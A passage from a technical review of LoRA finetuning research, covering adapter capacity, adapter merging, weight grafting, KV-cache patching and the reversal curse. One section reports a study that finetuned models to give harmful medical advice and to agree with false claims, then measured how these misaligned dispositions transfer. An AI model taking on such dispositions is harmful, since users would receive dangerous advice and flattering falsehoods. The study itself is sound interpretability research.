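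The small adapters probably didn't run out of capacity either. An adapter of rank 2 on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 5.2 million parameters, which can hold about ten million bits at 2 bits each. Even 20,000 tokens picked at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would carry only 340,000 bits. The adapters failed at a small fraction of the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured.

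Short training is the most likely reason. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps on eight examples at a time, or 12,000 examples in total. Tan and colleagues trained the rank-1 adapter on 3,200 random sequences for 16,000 steps, using each sequence 320 times.

A second experiment by Tan and colleagues gives an idea of how much repetition a random number needs. They planted eight-digit codes, worth 26.4 bits each, in the training data of a rank-4 adapter on the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B:

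| Times the training showed the code | Bits stored, of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 18.9 |
| 48 | 23.8 |

The adapter's 2.2 million parameters gave it enough capacity, but the optimiser needs many small steps to learn a number that the model's existing knowledge doesn't help predict.

### Splitting the data among several adapters

If small adapters are efficient, a large body of facts could be divided among many of them. Back and colleagues tested this with 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook data. They trained one rank-32 adapter on all the data and eight rank-4 adapters on an eighth each, keeping the total number of parameters the same. For each test question, the program loaded the correct small adapter. The eight small adapters stayed accurate, but the single large one did not.

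Repetition may again explain much of this. An entry takes roughly 25 tokens, so the phone book has about 2,500 entries. If every adapter trained for the same 1,500 steps, as the listed settings suggest, the large adapter trained on each entry about five times, and each small adapter trained on its entries about 37 times. The experiment can't separate the benefit of splitting the data from the benefit of more training per entry.

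In practice, the program also has to choose the right adapter for each question. Back and colleagues tested this with PaperQA, which they built from the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers, with one adapter for each paper. Choosing the adapter with a standard text-similarity search gave worse results than using a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

Loading several likely candidates at once reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one, but the adapters then interfere. The simplest way to combine N adapters is to add their corrections:

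ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N

For a question about the first paper, only B₁A₁ is useful, and the other terms add unrelated changes to the output. In the tests, this sum made performance collapse. Dividing it by N repaired most of the damage but left the useful correction at 1/N of its strength. The best method, TIES, discards the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts between the adapters before merging them. With three candidates, it roughly matched the single adapter.

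Back and colleagues also tested merging without the search step. They merged one to five adapters that together contained exactly the papers needed, and scores still fell with every adapter they added. Merging also lowered scores on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts, where they scored answers by how much of the reference wording they contained. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.1 without help, 27.1 with a single adapter, and 22.4 with three merged adapters, each trained on a different part of the text. With the document itself in the prompt, it scored 33.8.

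### Raw text fills an adapter badly

PhoneBook uses the same question in training and testing. For documents, the form of the training text makes a large difference. Back and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on several forms of the PaperQA introductions, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the original text. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers to 450 questions from 0 to 10.

| Training text | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
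|---|---|---|---|
| Original introduction | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 questions with answers | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| 40 questions, 8 summaries | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| Original, 40 questions, 8 summaries, 4 rewrites | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Summaries and rewrites alone also beat the original text, though by less than questions did. The gain from questions is much smaller for Qwen than for Llama. Part of that gain probably also comes from the test, since 40 questions about a text of about 900 tokens cover most of what could be asked about it.

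*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* reports a starker difference between training on questions and answers and training on raw text. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per document for 40 long documents, half stories and half patient records, on Qwen3-4B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They then asked questions without showing the model the document. Their scores again measure overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Adapters trained on questions and answers reached 0.19 to 0.26. Adapters trained to predict the raw text scored hardly better than the model without an adapter.

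Another of their training formats helps explain why. When the training prompt included the source passage along with the question, the score dropped to between 0.11 and 0.13. The model could copy the answer from the passage, so the loss was already low and the gradient did little to write the answer into the adapter.

Overlap between training and test questions can't account for much here, because Zuo and colleagues found that loosely similar pairs made up less than 0.6% of the training questions. The amount of training might account for a good deal. The team wrote four question-answer pairs for each 64-word passage, so at four passes over the data the question adapters received about four times as many updates as the raw-text adapters.

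Both studies trained the raw-text adapters on a single version of each document, without the varied wording that was decisive in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The two studies are therefore not evidence against document finetuning in general.

### Why documents saturate an adapter early

For several reasons, an adapter usually holds fewer ordinary facts than its bit capacity suggests, even though such facts are easier to compress than random sequences.

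The loss covers every token of a document, and most tokens are unrelated to the fact of interest. Suppose a 500-token article names the owner of the ice cream carts, and its wording averages 2 bits of information per token. The article then contains about 1,000 bits, and the name accounts for perhaps 20 or 30 of them. An adapter trained for a long time on a few articles can therefore lower its loss most by storing their wording.

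The model also has to recall a useful fact in response to many different questions, whereas a random sequence is cued only by its own beginning. The vectors for similar names or similar questions overlap, which produces the interference described earlier. Where the new fact contradicts an old one, as in CounterFact, the adapter has to overcome the model's existing preference before the answer changes.

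Even a model trained from scratch stores facts inefficiently. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a model with 31 million weights on a table of invented facts about 120,000 subjects, with one of 400 possible values for each of six attributes. They chose the number of subjects so that the model would be nearly full, and after 460 passes through the data it gave the right value 95% of the time. They estimate that it held 0.65 bits per weight, a sixth of what full finetuning stored in the random-sequence test.

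Many finetuning runs fall far short of the adapter's capacity. When Tan and colleagues trained the 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, which the model could mostly do already, it stored about 193 bits specific to those examples. How much capacity a run uses depends on what lowers the loss on its training data.

### MLP layers or attention layers

Of the three adapters with about 37,000 parameters in the tiny model's table, the one on the MLP matrices stored about 1.5 times as much as the one on the attention matrices, in every run and at every training length. Tan and colleagues found a wider gap on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where an MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and an attention adapter of nearly the same size stored 0.53. They note that attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so a better learning rate might narrow the gap.

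Since the data was random, the gap can't come from any link between MLP layers and factual knowledge in pretraining. Tan and colleagues suggest that it arises because an MLP adapter changes the vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. An attention adapter can only change how the layer weighs and averages information from earlier positions, which is a less direct way to store an arbitrary token.

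The result is similar with real text. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on Wikipedia articles, with adapters of equal size on either the MLP or the attention matrices. To test for facts, they wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the name of the English town of Oldham comes from "Aldehulme" or "Aldenhume", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The MLP adapters scored higher. But giving the right sentence a higher probability is easier than generating it, and the paper doesn't claim that the result holds for other models.

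Zuo and colleagues compared three placements for their document adapters, using DoRA, a LoRA variant that also trains the lengths of the weight vectors. Without the document in the prompt, adapters on only the MLP matrices scored 0.207 on the stories and 0.231 on the patient records. Adapters on all the matrices, including attention, scored about the same, at 0.208 and 0.221. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than MLP-only ones.

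Back and colleagues also found that MLP adapters beat attention adapters at every rank they tried, but this comparison favors MLP adapters because, in Llama-3.1-8B, they have about twice as many parameters as attention adapters of the same rank.

Their test of depth doesn't have this problem. They adapted either the first or the last 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so the adapters were the same size. Adapters on the early layers generally did better and saturated later, most clearly on CounterFact, where they occasionally beat an adapter on all 32 layers. On PhoneBook at low ranks, the two halves were about equal. One likely reason for the early layers' advantage is that a change to a late layer has few layers after it to act through. Some low-rank adapters on only part of the model failed to train reliably, so the team adapted all layers in its main experiments.

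When Iofinova and Alistarh changed one or a few facts in their small model, by contrast, attention-only adapters tended to preserve more of the remaining facts than MLP adapters that made the change equally well. Adapters on the MLP matrices or on all layers were better at making the model forget one attribute of every subject. The smaller edits changed so few facts that capacity can hardly have mattered, and an adapter's effect on older knowledge is separate from how much it can hold.

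These capacity measurements don't show which layers a model uses to look up a finetuned fact when several could hold it. Finding that out requires intervening on the model as it runs.

### Is the required update low-rank?

A low-rank update is enough to change one fact. Iofinova and Alistarh tested ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that adds a rank-one term to a single MLP matrix. It succeeded in about 95% of attempts to change one fact. LoRA also succeeded at rank 32, the lowest rank they tried, on matrices with a full rank of 256.

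Changing ten facts to the same new value also worked at rank 32, but changing them to ten different values took at least rank 64. Different values require more directions than a shared one, but ten independent associations need a rank of at most ten, so most of those 64 directions probably helped with training rather than storing the facts.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* that some kinds of learning need much more capacity. They trained models to hold conversations that follow a flowchart, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim, where the right next step depends on everything the customer has said so far. The travel model, an Alibaba model with three billion weights, was trained on 1,912 model-written conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the customer and graded the results. Full finetuning scored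 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 for carrying out the task correctly, while LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54, with the lowest score at rank 128.

To explain the failure, the team examined how full finetuning had changed each weight matrix. Any change ΔW can be written as a sum of rank-one terms, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each uᵢ and vᵢ is a direction of length one and σᵢ is the size of that term. The update energy is the sum of all the σᵢ², and the share captured at rank r is the fraction that comes from the r largest terms. No matrix of rank r can capture more. In the travel model the mean effective rank, a measure of how many terms matter, was 888, although Dennis and colleagues don't define it exactly. The top 128 terms captured 42.5% of the energy on average, but only 27 to 30% in the MLP matrices. The figures were similar for models trained on the other two procedures.

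They conclude that LoRA lacks the capacity for procedures. But the measurement shows only that a rank-128 adapter couldn't copy the update that full finetuning happened to make, not that the model needed that update. Modern optimisers adjust every weight at every step, so an update may consist of a small useful part and a large diffuse remainder that does nothing for the task, and energy includes both. Cutting the full update down to its top 128 terms and testing the resulting model would show whether the model needs the rest, but the study reports no such test.

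Its other results suggest that the adapters didn't run out of capacity. The travel model's rank-16 adapter has 13 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 13,600 bits for each training conversation of 4 to 17 turns. The LoRA model predicted held-out conversations slightly better than the fully finetuned one, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. It had learned how such conversations sound but didn't reliably follow the procedure.

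The way LoRA was trained may have contributed to this. The LoRA model's held-out loss was lowest after three passes through the data and then rose, yet Dennis and colleagues list 20 passes for their comparison of ranks. They report picking the best checkpoint for full finetuning but not for LoRA, and they tried only one learning rate for LoRA. A second judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the results in the same order but with a smaller difference, scoring full finetuning at 4.32 and LoRA at 3.10 to 3.69.

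### LoRA against full finetuning

Earlier studies disagree about whether LoRA learns as well as full finetuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics, partly on billions of tokens of plain text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned clearly less than full finetuning but did less damage to the model's other abilities. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported that LoRA matches full finetuning as long as the data doesn't exceed the adapter's capacity and the adapter covers the MLP layers. Adapters on attention layers alone performed worse.

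The amount of data probably accounts for most of this disagreement. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with seven billion weights can hold at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. A model that learned a tenth of a bit per token from a corpus of one billion tokens would learn more than that. A typical set of instructions or invented news articles is thousands of times smaller than such a corpus.

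In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA and fully finetuned models that performed about equally well on the task they were finetuned for, and found that the two methods had changed the weights in different ways. LoRA, unlike full finetuning, had introduced large new directions that barely resemble any direction in the original matrices, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Despite their similar scores on the new task, the models with intruder dimensions were worse at predicting the kind of text they had seen in pretraining.

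The finding also weakens the argument from effective rank, because if two differently shaped updates can produce the same performance, the high rank of one doesn't prove that the task requires high rank.

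## Weight swapping and patching: where a finetuned fact is retrieved

To find where a finetuned model retrieves a fact, researchers run the base and finetuned models on the same prompt and swap either activations or weights between them. The choice affects what they can conclude.

### Why activation patching isn't enough

Suppose a finetuned model completes "The entrepreneur behind the ice cream carts is" with "Lila" and its base model doesn't. A researcher copies the residual stream after block 20, at the last token, from the finetuned run into the base run, and the base model now answers "Lila". The copied stream includes everything the first 20 blocks wrote at that position, so the result doesn't show which block retrieved the name. Block 20 may have looked it up, or block 8 may have, or the attention layer in block 15 may have fetched it from the position of "carts", where an earlier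 MLP layer had put it. Copying the base model's stream into the finetuned run has the same problem, because it replaces both what block 20 added and what earlier blocks wrote.

Patching the output of a single component narrows the problem without solving it. Write f(h; W) for the output of a component with weights W that receives the vector h, and mark the finetuned model's versions with a prime. In the base model, the component normally produces f(h; W). The two kinds of swap replace this with

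activation patching: f(h′; W′)

weight grafting: f(h; W′)

An activation patch changes both a component's input and its weights. If the answer appears, the new weights may have produced it, but the old weights might also have produced it from h′ if an earlier component had already retrieved the fact. A weight graft changes only the weights and runs them on the vector the base model has computed by that point. If the answer appears, the new weights must have added something the residual stream didn't contain.

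In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) make this swap separately at each token position. Before processing each token of the prompt, their program loads the finetuned weights for the chosen components, and afterwards it restores the base weights. The attention layers keep what they computed at earlier positions, so a later position that runs on base weights can still use information computed with finetuned weights. Older grafting methods use one blended model for every token, so they can identify which weights matter but not at which positions.

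### A thousand invented films

The researchers used a program to generate 1,000 film records. In one, Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole, both real actors, star in an invented science-fiction film called *The Day*, set in an invented city called Amberview. The researchers turned each record into text with ten templates, five for short articles about the film's release and five for single sentences or question-answer pairs. This produced about 10,000 training examples, so the models were trained on questions as well as documents.

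They trained four models on these texts: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-1.1-2B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 XL. They used full finetuning, without an adapter, for ten passes through the data. The main test prompts have the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and the model has to continue with the co-star's name. An answer counts as correct if the first token of the right name is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

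| Where the model uses finetuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the finetuned model, in all four models |
| Everywhere except those two places | Near zero, like the base model |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma; strong in Llama, much weaker in Pythia and GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

Nief and colleagues conclude that models retrieve a finetuned fact in two ways. In enrichment, the finetuned weights write information about the film into the residual stream while they process the actor's name, and the ordinary machinery of the base model extracts the co-star later. This resembles the account of pretrained facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In the other pathway, which the researchers call recall, the finetuned weights at the last token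 produce the co-star from a representation of the name that the base weights computed, and which therefore contains nothing about the new film. (Recall here means a step inside the model, a narrower sense than answering a question correctly.)

Either pathway alone can be enough in the four models as a group, but not in each of them. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, finetuned weights at every position except the last achieved almost nothing. The base weights at the last token couldn't turn what the finetuned weights wrote at the actor's name into an answer. GPT-2 XL did much better. It has 48 layers, the most of the four, and the researchers suggest that this depth may help it enrich names. They suspect that the newer models, Gemma and Llama, have more flexible attention, which can extract a fact even from a name that no finetuned layer has enriched.

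The last token was just as important when the prompt was a question ending in "An actor named", so the effect doesn't depend on a preposition such as "with". Results were also similar for invented actors and for real films with shuffled casts, where the new fact contradicts what the model may have learned in pretraining.

But the accuracy measure is generous. The paper lists the most likely next tokens for five random prompts where Gemma used finetuned weights only at the last token. The right name is in the top five for four prompts but first for only one. For one prompt, the model gave "John" a 90% probability and the right answer, "Uta", less than 1%. Even that is high for such a rare name, so the grafted weights probably carry something about this pair of actors. Nief and colleagues report the same overall pattern when only the top token counts, though each pathway alone does worse. They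 suggest that mixing weights leaves the model uncertain, so it falls back on common words and names.

### The weights behind last-token recall

Grafting at a position swaps all of the model's weights there, so it can't show which weights hold the fact. To find out, the researchers grafted individual matrices at the last token.

An attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the layer reads, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. The output matrix (O) converts that information into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

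The experiment uses two finetuned models that differ as little as possible. The task model was trained on sentences in which the same actor in each pair always came first, such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage". The relation model was trained on each pair in both orders. Models trained on one order usually can't answer in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse, so the task model has learned this kind of sentence but can't supply Herzog when prompted about Cage. The researchers then grafted parts of the relation model into the task model.

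In Gemma and Llama, the O matrices and the MLP layers together did nearly as well as all the attention and MLP weights. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Without the O matrices, top-5 accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Good performance also required both the widening and the narrowing matrices of the MLP layers. In the key-value picture, this suggests finetuning changed both what the units respond to and what they output. The query, key and value matrices hardly mattered, presumably because both models had already learned to process sentences of this form.

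This graft shows only what the second order added, because the task model had already seen every pair of actors, though in the wrong order. A further experiment avoids this problem by using a task model finetuned on entirely different actors and films, and combining parts of it with parts of the relation model inside the base model. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the experiment took the query, key and value matrices from the task model and the O matrices and MLP layers from the relation model. Also grafting in the task model's attention weights at the first actor's name raised top-5 accuracy to 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Grafting in its MLP layers there instead gave about the same accuracy as the last-token graft alone.

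The task model was never trained on these actors as a pair, so its attention weights can't have supplied the co-star. More likely, they put the name into the form the late layers had learned to respond to. The gradient formula predicts this sort of dependence, because training ties an output to the input vector the layer received during training, and a base model computes a slightly different vector for the same name.

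These results differ from those of Geva and colleagues, who found that blocking attention damaged retrieval of pretrained facts more than blocking MLP layers did. Unlike a weight graft, blocking a layer removes everything that passes through it. The two experiments also test different things, because a model needs attention to carry information about the actor to the end of the prompt even if finetuning a new fact barely changes how it does so.

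Zhang and colleagues, whose models learned invented biographies, found another sign that attention plays a general role. They searched for the smallest set of weights that restores fact recall. Models trained on a mixture of biographies and questions performed better with fewer of these weights than models trained in two stages. The weights shared by the two kinds of text mattered more in the mixed models, and over 60% of the shared weights in attention heads were in the top 10% of the heads.

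### Closer to ordinary finetuning

Templated text is more uniform than real documents, so Nief and colleagues also finetuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each. Grafting at the first name and the last token again came close to the finetuned model, and grafting everywhere else again did no better than the base model. Either pathway alone was weaker than in the templated experiment, so they also reported whether the right name was among the top 50 tokens. The sample is small, and they can't rule out that the pretraining data already contained some information about the films.

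A single pathway also recovered less of the finetuned model's performance under gentler training, in which the team cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and mixed in 10,000 examples of web text and film reviews. They made these changes partly because the harsher training had damaged the models' other abilities. Both tests are closer to how people usually finetune models on documents, so facts learned that way may depend more on finetuned weights acting at both positions.

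This study did not use LoRA for finetuning. Grafting an adapter would be simpler than grafting ordinary weights, since it only requires adding or omitting the correction (a/r)BA at a given layer and position. The two patching studies that do use LoRA involve tasks other than learning new facts, so their findings are only indirect evidence of where a finetuned fact is retrieved.

### An adapter on attention, an effect through MLP layers

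Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained rank-8 adapters on only the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used four datasets that teach a model to follow instructions: Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming tasks, and Dolly, a collection of human-written prompts and answers.

To measure how much a component contributes, the researchers intervene on its output and record how far the probability of the model's preferred token shifts:

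S = |p(with the component) − p(without it)|

They average S over a set of inputs for every attention and MLP layer. MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention layers for 41.6%. The split was almost the same for all four datasets. Within attention, the adapters on the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the effect, and the adapters on the query and key matrices for about 27% each.

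The adapters stored nothing in the MLP layers, whose weights were frozen. They altered what the attention layers wrote into the residual stream, and the MLP layers in later blocks responded to the altered vectors. Because the experimenters chose which weights to train, this is an unusually clear example of a layer carrying an effect that it doesn't store.

The 58.4% is also hard to interpret because disabling a whole MLP layer removes that layer's ordinary work along with any response to the adapter. Layers' scores in the untouched base model correlated at 0.63 to 0.89 with their scores after LoRA training, which suggests that the measure largely picks out layers that were already important. As a check, Zuo, Huang and Wang replaced a layer's output with its output from a run without the adapter, which isolates the adapter's effect better. They report that the effect through the MLP layers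 also appears in this test.

Which layers mattered depended partly on the task. For each dataset, the researchers picked the seven highest-scoring of the model's 24 layers. Only the first three layers were in all four lists, and pairs of lists shared about four layers on average. That is twice the overlap expected from random lists, but layers that matter for one kind of training still may not matter for another.

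### Swapping what the model remembers of the prompt

Each attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it has processed. Later tokens use these stored keys and values, called the KV cache, to retrieve information. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this cache, so swapping it separates reading the prompt from writing the answer.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used this to compare base models with LoRA-finetuned versions. They trained rank-32 adapters on both attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts with matching responses and computing the loss on the responses alone. Their twelve tasks fall into three groups:

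- Conventions, such as always answering in German or in lowercase.
- Dispositions, such as giving harmful medical advice or agreeing with false claims about geography.
- Capabilities, such as converting Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols, or extracting records from text in a fixed format.

When a base model generated an answer from a finetuned model's cache, it usually took on the finetuned model's conventions, and often its dispositions. Qwen2.5-7B finetuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while its base model on its own never did. When the base model used the finetuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Capabilities mostly didn't transfer, although those for the phonetic tasks did in part. When a finetuned model instead used the base model's cache, it mostly lost the conventions and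 dispositions but kept much more of the capabilities.

For at least the first token of the answer, copying the finetuned cache for every prompt token except the last is equivalent to weight grafting that uses finetuned weights everywhere except at the last token. By this test, the invented films behaved like capabilities in three of the four models that Nief and colleagues studied. Using finetuned weights to read the prompt wasn't enough, and the models also needed them when giving the answer. A plausible reason for the difference between the groups is that a base model can already write German and only needs a signal to do so, but it doesn't know who starred in an invented film.

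Much of the transferred effect came from a few tokens, mainly in the system prompt and in the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. The last token of the prompt was often especially important. These tokens are the same in every training example. In a single training step, an input that every example shares produces a shared correction, which fits Loos and Eberle's suggestion that such finetuning may work like steering written into the prompt. Documents have no chat markers, so document finetuning can't use those positions in the same way.

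The cache can hold more than these adapters put into it. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which researchers trained a cache directly and matched the accuracy of finetuning on reasoning tasks. Capabilities therefore fail to transfer because of what ordinary finetuning writes into the cache.

Training settings also changed where a behaviour appeared. Qwen2.5-7B trained to answer in German at a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁵ stopped doing so when it used the base model's cache for all but the last prompt token. With the same cache, it still answered in German 64% of the time when trained at 10⁻⁴ and 86% of the time at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Fully finetuned models showed the same pattern at learning rates about eight times lower. LoRA rank had no effect at 10⁻⁵, but at 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10 to 17% of answers stayed German for ranks up to 8 and 65% did at rank 512.

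So the same learned behavior can end up in different parts of the process depending on how aggressively the model is trained, and the film results may not apply to LoRA. Nief and colleagues used full finetuning at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate in the German experiment, 92% of answers stayed German on the base model's cache. A gentler LoRA run on the same films might depend less on the last token.

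### From "retrieved here" to "stored here"

The place where an intervention shows a model retrieving a fact may not be where the fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer an editing method should change to replace a fact. If tracing found where a model stores a fact, one would expect edits there to work best.

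One reply is that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored, because an edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes without changing the original fact. A successful edit to layer 5, for example, doesn't rule out that the fact was in layer 15. This is a reasonable defence of tracing as a description of the model, but anyone who accepts it has to drop the practical claim that tracing shows where to edit.

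Nief and colleagues note that edits in many different places seem able to change what a language model knows. If so, a successful edit at the layer that tracing picked out is not good evidence that the fact was stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025) raise this doubt in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* The success of ROME on middle MLP layers, and of later methods that also edit attention weights, is therefore clearer evidence of where researchers can put a fact than of where pretraining put it.

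Weight grafting gives stronger evidence about storage than causal tracing does, at least for finetuned facts. The base model never learned the invented films, so if it names the right co-star far more often than chance after a graft, the information about the pair must have come from the grafted weights. Facts from pretraining don't allow this comparison because there is no earlier model without the fact, and an activation restored in causal tracing might carry information from anywhere upstream.

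The inference still has limits. A successful graft shows that the grafted weights contain enough information, given the rest of the model, but other weights may hold a second copy. GPT-2 XL can answer fairly well without finetuned weights at the last token, so it must be using something that those weights wrote earlier in the prompt. The failure of grafts at all the other positions rules out those positions but not any weight matrices, because the same matrices operate at every position. Nief and colleagues also tried only some of the possible combinations of weights, and they didn't test whether an edit works best in the late layers that their grafts identified.

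Zuo, Huang and Wang tested whether causal importance helps in choosing which layers to train. They zeroed the output of each attention and MLP layer in a frozen base model, ranked the layers by the effect, and trained adapters on only the top 8 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At rank 16, these adapters averaged 59.1% accuracy on eight common-sense tests, against 56.9% for adapters on all layers. In a separate test with 12 of 36 layers, adapters on the chosen layers gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) 25% lower than adapters on randomly chosen layers and 12% lower than adapters on the first 12.

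That is some evidence that localisation can help decide where to put an adapter. But the advantage disappeared on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and the main comparison used a single random seed. The reported gaps imply that adapters on the best choice of 12 layers had a perplexity of about 12, compared with 5.75 for adapters on all 36. None of the tests required the model to learn new facts, so they don't address Hase and colleagues' objection, which concerns facts.

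Where a LoRA adapter stores a fact depends partly on which matrices and layers the experimenter chooses to adapt. Back and colleagues found that early-layer adapters did better on counterfactual statements than late-layer ones, whereas full finetuning on the films put much of the retrievable information in the last quarter of the layers in two smaller models. Both results can be true, because a fact in the early layers can reach the answer through enrichment, and a fact in the late layers can reach it through recall at the last token.

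## Reasoning tests: why a memorised fact often goes unused

A model that can recall a finetuned fact when asked directly may still fail when the fact is only one step towards the answer. Researchers first noticed this with reversed questions and questions that chain two facts together. Later work has shown that both failures depend heavily on the training data.

### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023 and described it as a failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more carefully. Suppose the training text presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation such as "is the mother of" and its inverse, R⁻¹, is "is the child of". The curse is a failure to supply A when given B and R⁻¹. The verb "is" plays no special role, and swapping the two names doesn't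 always give a true statement, since a robin is a bird but a bird need not be a robin.

The gradient formula for a single layer predicts this failure. When a model trains on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", the update links a vector representing Herzog to a higher score for "Nicolas". A question about Cage needs the reverse link, which no position in the training text produces. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which one matrix holds all the associations. One block of the matrix maps first entities to second entities, and another maps second entities to first. Training only on the forward facts leaves the second block at exactly zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any wrong one.

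*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments using facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities linked by relations. The models failed to reverse facts because of the left-to-right order of the text, not because they didn't understand that two relations were inverses. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

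The reversal curse should therefore be a smaller problem for document finetuning than for finetuning on one-line facts. If some articles mention the ice cream carts before their owner and others mention the owner first, the model is trained in both directions. If every article presents a detail in the same order, the model may still fail to recall it in reverse.

### Two new facts in one question

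Varying the order doesn't help with questions that combine two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested such questions directly, using invented sets of three linked entities in which one fact leads from the first entity to the second and another from the second to the third. The researchers finetuned models on questions about the single facts and, for some of the sets, also on the combined question, to encourage the models to learn how to chain facts in general. They then asked the combined question about the remaining sets.

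Every model tested answered the single questions with high accuracy. On the combined questions, accuracy was high when the models could write out their reasoning first and no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The models knew both facts but could connect them only by writing out their reasoning, not within the computation that produces the first word of an answer.

### The knowing-using gap

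*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same failure with real facts that were new to the models. The facts came from two knowledge graphs, one biomedical and one about academic publications. Before finetuning, the models answered 4 to 6% of the direct questions correctly.

In one biomedical example, the training data contains two questions with short answers. The gene or protein expressed in embryo is IGFBP3, and the drug that targets IGFBP3 is Mecasermin. The chaining test asks which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo. To answer, the model has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3, which the question doesn't mention, and then to the drug. Another test, intersection, asks what two entities have in common. For example, the model learns separately that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin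 and that it carries the drug Propiolactone, and the test asks which protein carries both.

Dai and colleagues trained six Qwen and Llama models, with one to eight billion weights, on 1,000 facts at a time. They used rank-8 LoRA adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, made 50 passes through the data and computed the loss only on the answers. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models. The patched rows come from an experiment described below.

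| Test | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 99–100% | 97–99% |
| Chaining | 8–18% | 5–8% |
| Chaining, best patch | 32–54% | 18–31% |
| Intersection | 77–87% | 93–98% |
| Intersection, best patch | 92–99% | 99–100% |

Dai and colleagues call the difference between recall and use the knowing-using gap. The gap is small for intersection questions, probably because those are easier than they look. A model that answers ALB whenever it sees either drug will get the example right without comparing the two.

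The adapters had enough capacity to store the facts. When the team varied the number of facts given to Qwen2.5-3B from 10 to 10,000, recall stayed at 98% or above, but chaining accuracy stayed between 8 and 18% for every set of at least 100 facts. Larger models didn't close this gap between recall and chaining.

Some of the chaining questions have many reasonable answers, but the grading accepts only the ones listed for each question. For example, an embryo expresses thousands of genes, so a biologist could name many drugs. This may lower the scores a little, but it can't explain why the same models give the listed answer far more often after the researchers rearrange their activations.

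### Self-patching

That rearrangement is a form of activation patching that Dai and colleagues call self-patching. It uses one finetuned model and one question, and it moves a vector between layers:

1. Run the model on the chaining question and save the residual stream at the tokens of the starting entity, "embryo", after a source layer, for example layer 27 of 36.
2. Run the model on the same question again and, after a target layer such as layer 18, overwrite the stream at those tokens with the saved vectors.
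3. Let the remaining layers run and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

A model with 36 layers gives a map of 1,296 cells, each recording whether one move produces the right answer. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same, show the unmodified model's result. Because the saved vectors come from the model's own processing of the question, a successful move shows that the model already had the information it needed at that entity but hadn't used it.

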